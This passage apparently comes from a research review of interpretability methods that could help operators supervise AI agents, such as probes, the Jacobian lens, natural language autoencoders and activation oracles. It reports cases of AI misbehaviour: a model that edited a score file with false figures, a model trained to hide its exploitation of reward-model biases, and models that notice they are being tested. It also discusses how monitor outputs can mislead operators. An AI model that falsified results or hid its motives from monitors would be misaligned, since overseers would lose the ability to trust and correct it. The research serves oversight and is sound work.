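$$\text{score}(E) = \frac{|\{x \in P : E \text{ applies}\}| + |\{x \in N : E \text{ doesn't apply}\}|}{|P| + |N|}$$

4. The researchers used the best candidate as a search term on Google Images and showed the results to the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the new images activated the unit.

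Labels were confirmed for 20 of the 64 units. In a further statistical test on more new images, 19 of the 20 responded significantly more strongly to images that matched their label than to other images. Testing on new images is a strength, because a class could easily separate two sets of old photographs by coincidence. But the 80 per cent rule does not measure how often a unit responds to images that don't match its label. A unit with the confirmed label "building" might respond to most street scenes, including those without a building.

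| | Autoencoder with generated labels | Concept induction |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a name | A learned feature | A single unit |
| Where the name comes from | A language model's description | Classes in an ontology |
| How researchers test it | Predicting activations on new text | Measuring activations on new images |
| What a reasoner can do with it | Very little | Derive further facts from the hierarchy |

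Concept induction also needs inputs that someone has described in the ontology's terms. This is feasible for photographs of rooms and streets, but much harder for the text an agent reads. Most of the 64 units had no confirmed label, perhaps because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Autoencoders are meant to solve this problem.

### From concepts to propositions

Named features give a list of active concepts, but Chalmers objected that the same concepts can form different propositions. Early attempts to detect propositions trained a separate probe for each one. Chalmers describes work from 2021 that probed a network for facts about a miniature world, such as whether the chest contains the key.

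Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built propositions from separately detected parts. The model they used, a version of Llama 2 called Tulu-2-13b, is now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still the clearest example of its kind. Suppose the input is "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." One probe detects the names Alice and Bob in the activations, and another detects the countries Laos and Peru. The remaining task is to work out which person lives in which country.

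Earlier work had found that a model's activation for a word like "Alice" is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the word's meaning and one that links it to other words. If Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, Alice and Laos have matching link vectors, as do Bob and Peru. To find the part of the activation that carries these links, the researchers erased them, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then looked for small changes that restored the right answers, and found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. When they swapped these dimensions between the two names, the model generally answered as if the two people had swapped countries, which is evidence that it uses the links.

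For each country, the method picks the name whose link vector matches best and records a proposition such as *LivesIn(Alice, Laos)*. It does the same for jobs and favourite foods. The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences about two people, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model direct questions about each text. The table gives the average overlap between the six true propositions and the extracted ones, measured as the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in either.

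| Text | Probes | Asking the model | Probes, with a misleading instruction | Asking, with a misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The misleading instruction, "Always answer the opposite," ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. In another test, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers then had no overlap with the truth, but the probes still scored 0.68. These results are encouraging for monitoring models that give false answers. However, the overlap scores give credit for partly correct results. The probes got all six propositions right for only 55 per cent of the stories and 26 per cent of the translations.

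Feng and colleagues used four short lists of possible values, and their measure of links became noisy with three people. The method also has no step for negation, so it would probably turn "Alice has never lived in Laos" into *LivesIn(Alice, Laos)*. It extracts propositions stated in a text, whether or not the model treats them as true. If the supplier's email falsely stated that 4471 was unpaid, the probe could output that proposition even if the agent had disregarded the email.

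Later work has made progress on negation. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B to identify which proposition a premise was about, whether the premise affirmed or denied it, and whether the argument was valid. The probes were almost perfectly accurate by the middle layers, but the arguments were short logical puzzles with two premises and a fixed form.

Facts that change are a more serious obstacle. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move in and out of boxes, and probed the activation at the end of each text for the contents of all the boxes. The probes found no consistent record of the contents in Llama-3.1-70B. The model may instead look up the relevant moves when a question requires them. If the invoice agent works the same way, no single activation holds an up-to-date list of unpaid invoices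 for a probe to read.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published a different approach in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs neither labelled examples nor a separate naming step, because each of its patterns corresponds to a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

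The lens measures how a small change in an activation at one layer would affect what the model writes from that point on. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the earlier and the final layer. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

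Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every word:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

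"Norm" rescales the activation, the matrix $W_U$ produces the scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts matters because a pattern that leads to the word "spider" in only one context might do so by coincidence.

To test whether the model uses these patterns, the researchers mainly swapped one word's pattern for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

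| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| The model silently chooses a sport. Replace "soccer" with "rugby". | It reports that it chose rugby. |
| The model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replace "spider" with "ant". | The answer changes from 8 to 6. |
| Do the same for 50 questions that need an unstated middle step. | The expected new answer comes first in 70% of cases. |
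| Replace one country, month, animal or number with another before various questions about it. | The expected answer comes first in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 with a swap of double strength. |
| The model reads a Spanish passage. Replace "Spanish" with "French". | It names the language as French but continues the passage in Spanish. |
| Remove the ten strongest word patterns at each position, over a wide range of layers. | Questions with a middle step fail almost completely. Judging whether a text is positive or negative is unaffected. |

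The word patterns that the lens finds never account for more than 10 per cent of the activation's variance, and about 25 of them are active at once in the middle layers. The model evidently does most of its processing, including writing fluent Spanish, without them.

In an experiment relating the lens to ordinary probes, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for the unstated middle step in 90 questions and split its direction into two parts. The part made of lens patterns accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens patterns fixed. As in the study of the deception probe, most of what the probe picked up had little influence of its own on the answer.

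Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how the lens could help with supervision. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared among the lens's words. This would have been a useful warning, but the lens lists words without giving a proposition or the model's attitude to it. If "duplicate" appeared while the invoice agent was paying 4471, the agent might have recognised that it was paying twice and continued, or checked for an earlier payment and found none.

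Anthropic also published outside comments that it had invited, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In it, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark because it offers a mechanistic, testable version of global workspace theory, which they helped develop. The theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. They also note that human working memory holds only three or four items, that the brain sustains its activity through loops these models lack, and that Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. They suspect that the figure of 25 is inflated, since several words often describe one idea, and later analyses put the number of distinct ideas at about six.

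Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and was an author of the second Othello study, sets aside the comparison with the brain. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for the middle steps of a computation and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and to produce many false positives and some omissions. He thinks sparse autoencoders probably capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, but also more unimportant ones, and they cost more to train.

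Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping words had a weak effect on what the model reported. The tests involving several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model is weaker or the replication contained mistakes. For questions with a middle step, swapping in the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those results don't show that Qwen reasons through the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. For now, the strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's own models.

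### Concepts without a human word

The lens can return only items in the model's vocabulary, which limits the concepts it can identify. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found an example in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single items. A few of these, with meanings such as "what does it mean", appeared in the lens's output when the model processed crossword clues, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns, the model became worse at recognising puns and verse. For example, it responded to the pun "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the egg's nutritional value. The finding is preliminary, and suppression may have damaged the model in other ways. But if the pattern does represent something like "work out what kind of text this is", the lens would miss the same state in a model trained mainly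 on English, because an English vocabulary has no single item for it.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should coin words for such cases. Their premise is that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, so describing a machine in existing words will always distort it somewhat. They argue that a good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

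They also show how to teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. One such word made the model follow instructions about the length of its answers more closely, and another made its answers more varied. These results show that a coined word can control a model, but they are weaker support for their main claim, because length and variety are concepts that people already have. It is harder for people to learn a concept that only the machine has.

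In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They compared AlphaZero's activations along its preferred line of play with those along worse lines, and took directions that separated the two as candidate concepts. A candidate had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and choose better moves in new positions. It also had to be new, meaning that it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between top human players.

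In the final test, four leading grandmasters first solved positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first. The result is promising, but with only four players and different positions in the two rounds, practice and luck could account for some of the improvement.

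The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or definitions for the concepts. An operator could perhaps learn one of the invoice agent's concepts in the same way, by studying invoices that activate a feature and others that don't. Engineers could then name the feature and add it to the ontology, but a reasoner could infer nothing from the new term until someone had worked out how it relates to "invoice", "payment" and the other terms.

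## Translating internal activity into sentences

The Jacobian lens gives an operator only a list of words. A sentence such as "the agent remembers the first payment and is paying again anyway" would be far more informative, if it were true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning activations into sentences of this kind. Anthropic released the method in May 2026.

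### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Nobody knows what an activation means, so the researchers have no correct descriptions to train on. They instead reward accurate reconstruction, because they reason that if the activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain much of the same information.

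Training reduces the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\Big]$$

where $h$ is an activation, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $AV$ writes about it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild $h$ from that text. To report the result, the researchers compare this error with the error $V$ from always guessing the average activation. The score is called the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

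$$\text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gave an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gave an error of 0.15, the score would be 0.70.

The reconstructor outputs a list of numbers, so ordinary training can move that output closer to $h$. The researchers train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning instead, because its output is a choice of words. For their open-weight models, they have the verbaliser write several descriptions of the same activation and reward it most for the ones that lead to the best reconstructions.

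The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers prevent this with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser then learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. That alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During joint training, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbaliser's current word choices and those it made after the warm start keeps it close to the style it has already learned.

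Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by rewording them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the text's meaning. The quality of the writing declined steadily during training because nothing rewarded it.

### Planned rhymes and hidden motives

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break, before the model began the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

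The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the old and new versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between these to the model's activation at the line break. The second line now ended with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

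Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, odd answers became much more common, although the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

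The descriptions have also helped explain real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the language well before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate technique, which traces how features contribute to an output, supported this.

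Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports an auditing test. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 secretly motivated to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. Its developers had trained it on an invented research paper about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit many of those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, while hiding that it did so. The auditor, an AI agent, had to find the single motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other tools for examining activations.

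That is a clear improvement, though at least 85 per cent of attempts still failed. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later one mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Because the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, its weights also contained the secret, so a mention of reward models could have come partly from those weights rather than from the activation being described. This matters a lot to an operator who wants to know whether a hidden motive was active during a particular payment, but little to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has one.

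Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The descriptions showed this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. They treat these figures as useful for comparing tests, not as estimates of how strongly the model believes anything.

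### Invented details and cost

The descriptions contain many false statements. The one for the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors are usually related to the real subject, and claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about specific details. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring activations. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

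An operator can check some of these statements against the prompt. If the description of an activation from the invoice agent mentions a threatening email from the supplier, the operator can look for that email. The operator can't check a description like "the agent wants to clear the queue before the end of the day" in the same way.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token run would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for runs much longer than that. An operator would have to choose a few moments to examine, such as the point just before each payment.

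### Asking questions about an activation

Activation Oracles, from Karvonen and colleagues, take a question as well as an activation, so an operator can choose what to ask about, which the verbaliser doesn't allow. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that an oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as what a hidden instruction told the model to do or what text came just before the activation. The invoice agent's operator could ask an oracle, "Does the agent take 4471 to be unpaid?"

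The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked about unpaid invoices can make a plausible guess from the question, whereas a verbaliser that mentions an unpaid invoice does so without that cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented a story about memorable brand names. The oracles' narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

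Oracles can sometimes find information that isn't in the conversation. According to Denamganaï, Karvonen and colleagues recovered secrets that a model had been trained to hold but never revealed in its conversations. But Denamganaï also cites Millicent Li and co-authors, who found that existing benchmarks for such tools can be solved from the conversation alone, and that the tools often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. An oracle's answer about a late invoice could therefore come from its own general knowledge of late invoices.

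### Models trained to explain themselves

Another approach is to train a model on the results of experiments on itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and ran Qwen3-8B with and without it. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. In a second task, they replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a different sentence, and trained a copy to predict the effect. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another developer, to make the same predictions about Qwen. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

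| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, meaning that they can learn to explain themselves better than other models can. But the advantage may come from the explaining model being similar to the one it explains, rather than being the same model. When the task was to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, its predecessor Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but nearly caught up once the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

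An explanation of this kind makes a prediction that an operator can check. If a trained copy of the invoice agent's model predicted that the agent would not have paid without the stale note, the operator could remove the note and rerun the decision. The copy would be most useful where reruns are slow or costly. But it would first need training on thousands of reruns, and it could answer only the kinds of questions it had been trained on.

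### The dispute over introspection

Whether models can report on their own states without special training is more controversial. Much of the debate in 2026 concerned a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to the models' activations, and the models sometimes detected the change.

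*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and it must come from a representation *of* those states, not just from the states themselves. Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injection isn't in the input, but it doesn't establish the second. A simple rule that no one would describe as monitoring itself could also pass the test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large.

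Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had noticed real injections with very few false alarms, but they often reported an injection on these trials too. Even when the models were given a separate option to report a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. The researchers conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual, but they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection.

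Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, interpret similar results more generously. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent responses, and in none of 30 trials without one. But it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of cases at any layer, and three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald regard this as real but limited introspection, in which the model detects an anomaly and then guesses what it is. Some of the detections may just reflect a tendency to say yes. With a strong injection at the same layer, the model also reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, though this was well below its rate of detecting injections.

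The two papers agree on most of what the models do and differ mainly on whether to call it introspection. For an operator, it matters more that the models were so poor at naming the concept. A report that something is odd about a payment might be a good reason to pause the payment, but the report would not belong in a record of what the agent believed.

The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder is a separate model that reads a stored activation, so the method does not depend on introspection in this sense. The verbaliser's descriptions have to be judged like those of any outside observer.

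### A perfect score with the wrong words

Developers judge a natural language autoencoder mainly by how well it reconstructs activations. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth from the text.

Suppose the verbaliser describes the invoice agent's activations accurately. Now suppose it writes "paid" wherever it would have written "unpaid", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading the text. The rebuilt activations and the score stay the same, but the operator, who reads "paid" in the ordinary sense, is now wrong about whether each invoice has been paid.

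The proof takes one line. If $\sigma$ is any consistent, reversible change of wording and $\sigma^{-1}$ undoes it, then

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The left side is the altered pair and the right side is the original. Both get the same reconstruction score because the score depends only on the output of the whole round trip, but what the operator learns depends on the text in the middle.

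This shows the limits of what a score can guarantee, but it doesn't show that real autoencoders swap their words. The warm start and the penalty both keep the verbaliser close to ordinary English, and Denamganaï accepts that better reconstruction might go along with more truthful text among the autoencoders people actually train. Still, a similar failure has occurred in practice. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions. It scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one, but a language model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard version. The standard version's figure had been 21 per cent after its warm start and fell during joint training.

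### Matching conversations and rejecting false accounts

Denamganaï then tested whether the text helps a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones, using the published autoencoders for two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The test used 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each one, a language model wrote short true accounts of things like the topic and what the user did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one claim, for example "trademark" to "copyright", and up to eight more by changing two. Several automated monitors had to rank the true account above the false ones. Some read the autoencoder's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation, while others read the activation itself or the full transcript.

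A monitor can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, perhaps because the false ones are slightly awkward. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as a baseline:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The score is the share of false accounts that the monitor ranked below the true one. A language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 with the right evidence and 0.563 with the wrong evidence, so it gained 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12 per cent.

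In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were accurate accounts of other conversations, so the monitor only had to recognise which conversation the description came from. A score of about 0.5 is chance in this version. These are the results for Qwen:

| Monitor | Score for matching the conversation | Gain against close false accounts | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
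| Language model reading the description | 0.86 | 12% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor comparing the description with each account | 0.79 | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.86 | 17% | 5% |
| Language model reading the transcript | 0.97 | 99.7% | 92% |

The descriptions were enough to identify the conversation but contained little that would expose a false detail. The reconstructor's gain nearly vanished when Denamganaï reworded the true account, so the reconstructor had mostly been responding to wording. The language model did better on Gemma's descriptions, with a gain of about 25 per cent, but the transcript was still far more informative.

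A private code between verbaliser and reconstructor does not explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor had never been trained with Qwen's verbaliser, yet it did at least as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. An Activation Oracle for Gemma was no better, with a gain of 19 per cent, although Denamganaï gave it only the generic request "Describe this text", not specific questions.

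The comparison is somewhat unfair to the descriptions. Denamganaï had discarded false accounts that a judge with the transcript could not reject, which made a high score for the transcript likely. The probe also did badly, so some of the details may never have been in that one activation in an easily readable form. An operator can read the transcript to learn what a conversation was about, but the test still matters because it covers the easy case, in which someone can check the answer. If the descriptions don't clearly distinguish two checkable claims, an operator has little reason to trust them to distinguish "believes that 4471 is unpaid" from "wants to clear the queue".

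### A cause that the descriptions left out

Descriptions of activations would be most valuable for questions that the transcript can't answer. Denamganaï tested one such question, whether a hint changed a model's answer, by adapting the hint experiments used to study reasoning text. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some hints made the model switch to the letter they named, while others named the letter it would have chosen anyway. Both kinds of transcript show a hint followed by the matching answer, so only a run without the hint can distinguish them.

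A linear probe found some of this information in the activation just before the answer. Given one prompt of each kind, it ranked them correctly 72 to 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They covered the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Monitors that read them gained no more than 8 per cent.

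Similarly, a description of the invoice agent's state just before it pays might mention the invoice, the supplier and the payment form, but not the stale note that changed the outcome. The omission would not show that the note had no effect. The finding comes from small models and one position in each prompt, so the hint might have shown up in a description of another activation. Li and colleagues predicted the effects of hints much more successfully, but their model had trained on that exact question and could read the whole prompt. The reconstruction objective does not particularly favour mentioning a cause if other facts about the activation are more useful for rebuilding it.

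### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers an explanation of why descriptions can score well and still mislead. It divides a description into a part that identifies the state and a part that characterises what the state does. For example, a description of one of the invoice agent's activations might read, "The text concerns an overdue invoice from a regular supplier, and the agent is paying because it believes the first payment failed." The words about the invoice may be enough for the reconstructor to find roughly the right activation. If so, the reason for paying could be false or missing and the score would hardly change. If including the reason does bring the reconstruction closer to the original, it raises the score whether or not the reason is true.

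Anthropic already advises people to read the descriptions for themes and to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed". The researchers could confirm the language fault by finding the faulty data, but there may be nothing comparable to find for a hidden goal or a strategic deception in a working model. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic shows that some internal state responds to the difference between tests and real use, but that state might equally represent a belief about being tested or prompts that look artificial.

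Their criticism of the score is convincing, and it also weakens the advice to read for themes. The evidence that recurring, general claims are more reliable comes only from claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the same holds for claims about what a model believes or intends. A false reason could recur in ten descriptions if the verbaliser tends to supply the same plausible reason.

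However, Šekrst and Geld are too pessimistic about confirmation, at least for many of the questions an operator would ask. A claim about why the agent paid implies that it would have acted differently in other circumstances, and the operator can often create those circumstances. If the agent paid because it believed the first payment had failed, it should stop paying once the prompt contains clear proof that the payment went through. Engineers can also edit the reason in the description, rebuild the activation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as in the experiment with rewards. Šekrst and Geld recommend this second test but point out that it can't establish whether the state is a belief or, say, a representation of the instructions. An operator can usually accept that uncertainty if both readings predict the same behaviour. Confirmation is harder when a goal affects behaviour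 only in rare situations that nobody thinks to create.

They also propose recording the two parts of a description in separate fields and reporting how often the checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest. This would suit the record in a semantic framework. The entry for the second payment could list "concerns invoice 4471" as a claim checked against the prompt, and "believes the first payment failed" as a hypothesis, with a link to the rerun that supported or refuted it.

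## What operators are shown and what they gain from it

Suppose the invoice agent keeps a complete record of its run, with every prompt, every belief it acted on and a description of its activations before each payment. An operator with one minute to approve a payment can't read all of this. Someone has to choose the few items to show on the screen, then test whether they help the operator stop wrong payments.

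### Matching the explanation to the question

The *Explanation Ontology* (Chari and colleagues, 2023) is a vocabulary for making that choice. It links a user's question to a type of explanation, and each type to the outputs a system needs to supply it. It includes 15 types from earlier literature. The table applies five of them to the invoice agent.

| Type | What the operator asks | What the system needs |
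|---|---|---|
| Trace-based | What steps led to the payment? | A record of the steps |
| Contrastive | Why did the agent pay 4471 instead of marking it as settled? | The facts behind the payment, and the facts that would have led to the alternative |
| Counterfactual | What would it have done with a different ledger entry? | The result for a different set of inputs |
| Statistical | How often do requests like this turn out to be duplicates? | Figures on how often that happens |
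| Responsibility | Who can review the decision? | The name of the system's developer |

The ontology also states these needs as axioms, so a reasoner can work out which type an explanation belongs to. In one example, a user asks why a food recommendation program recommends creamed broccoli soup over tomato soup. The record contains the recommendation, facts in favour of the broccoli soup and facts against the tomato soup. The reasoner infers from this pattern that the explanation is contrastive.

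The same method would cut down the invoice agent's record as follows:

1. The operator asks why the agent paid 4471 instead of marking it as settled. The words "instead of" call for a contrastive explanation.
2. The ontology lists what such an explanation needs: the decision, the facts that led to it, an alternative, and the facts that would have led to the alternative.
3. The engineers find an output for each item. The trace contains the decision to pay and the note saying that the first payment had failed. A rerun with the bank's confirmation in the prompt ends with the agent marking the invoice as settled.
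4. The screen shows two sentences: "The agent paid because a note said that the first payment had failed. A confirmation from the bank would have led it to mark the invoice as settled."

The reasoner checks only that the record has the right pattern. It would accept the first sentence even if the agent had ignored the note, so the engineers also need to rerun the agent without the note.

The ontology is probably most useful before anyone builds the display. A designer who sees that answering counterfactual questions requires results for different inputs knows to save the full prompts for later reruns. Chari and colleagues tested the ontology with competency questions and with five examples from food, healthcare and finance, but neither test measured whether the explanations help anyone. In the group's earlier panels, clinicians wanted explanations connected to wider medical knowledge, not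 just to the model's data and methods.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

A display for live supervision has to show information before the operator asks for it. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed three levels of information that such a display could show all the time. They drew on the BDI model and on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

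| Level | What the display shows | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | "Paying invoice 4471 by bank transfer" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "A note says the first payment failed, and the invoice is due today" |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | "The supplier will have the money by 17:00. The bank has not confirmed that the first payment failed" |

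An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The model specifies what to display but not how to obtain it. A BDI agent's program can supply its goals and reasons directly. For a language model, the second level would probably come from its reasoning text, which may leave out the real cause of its action.

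Chen and colleagues judge a display by what operators then do:

| The agent's proposal | The operator's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and puts it right | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it but makes another mistake | Error |

A good display increases both proper use and proper disuse. Chen and colleagues don't expect it to always increase trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

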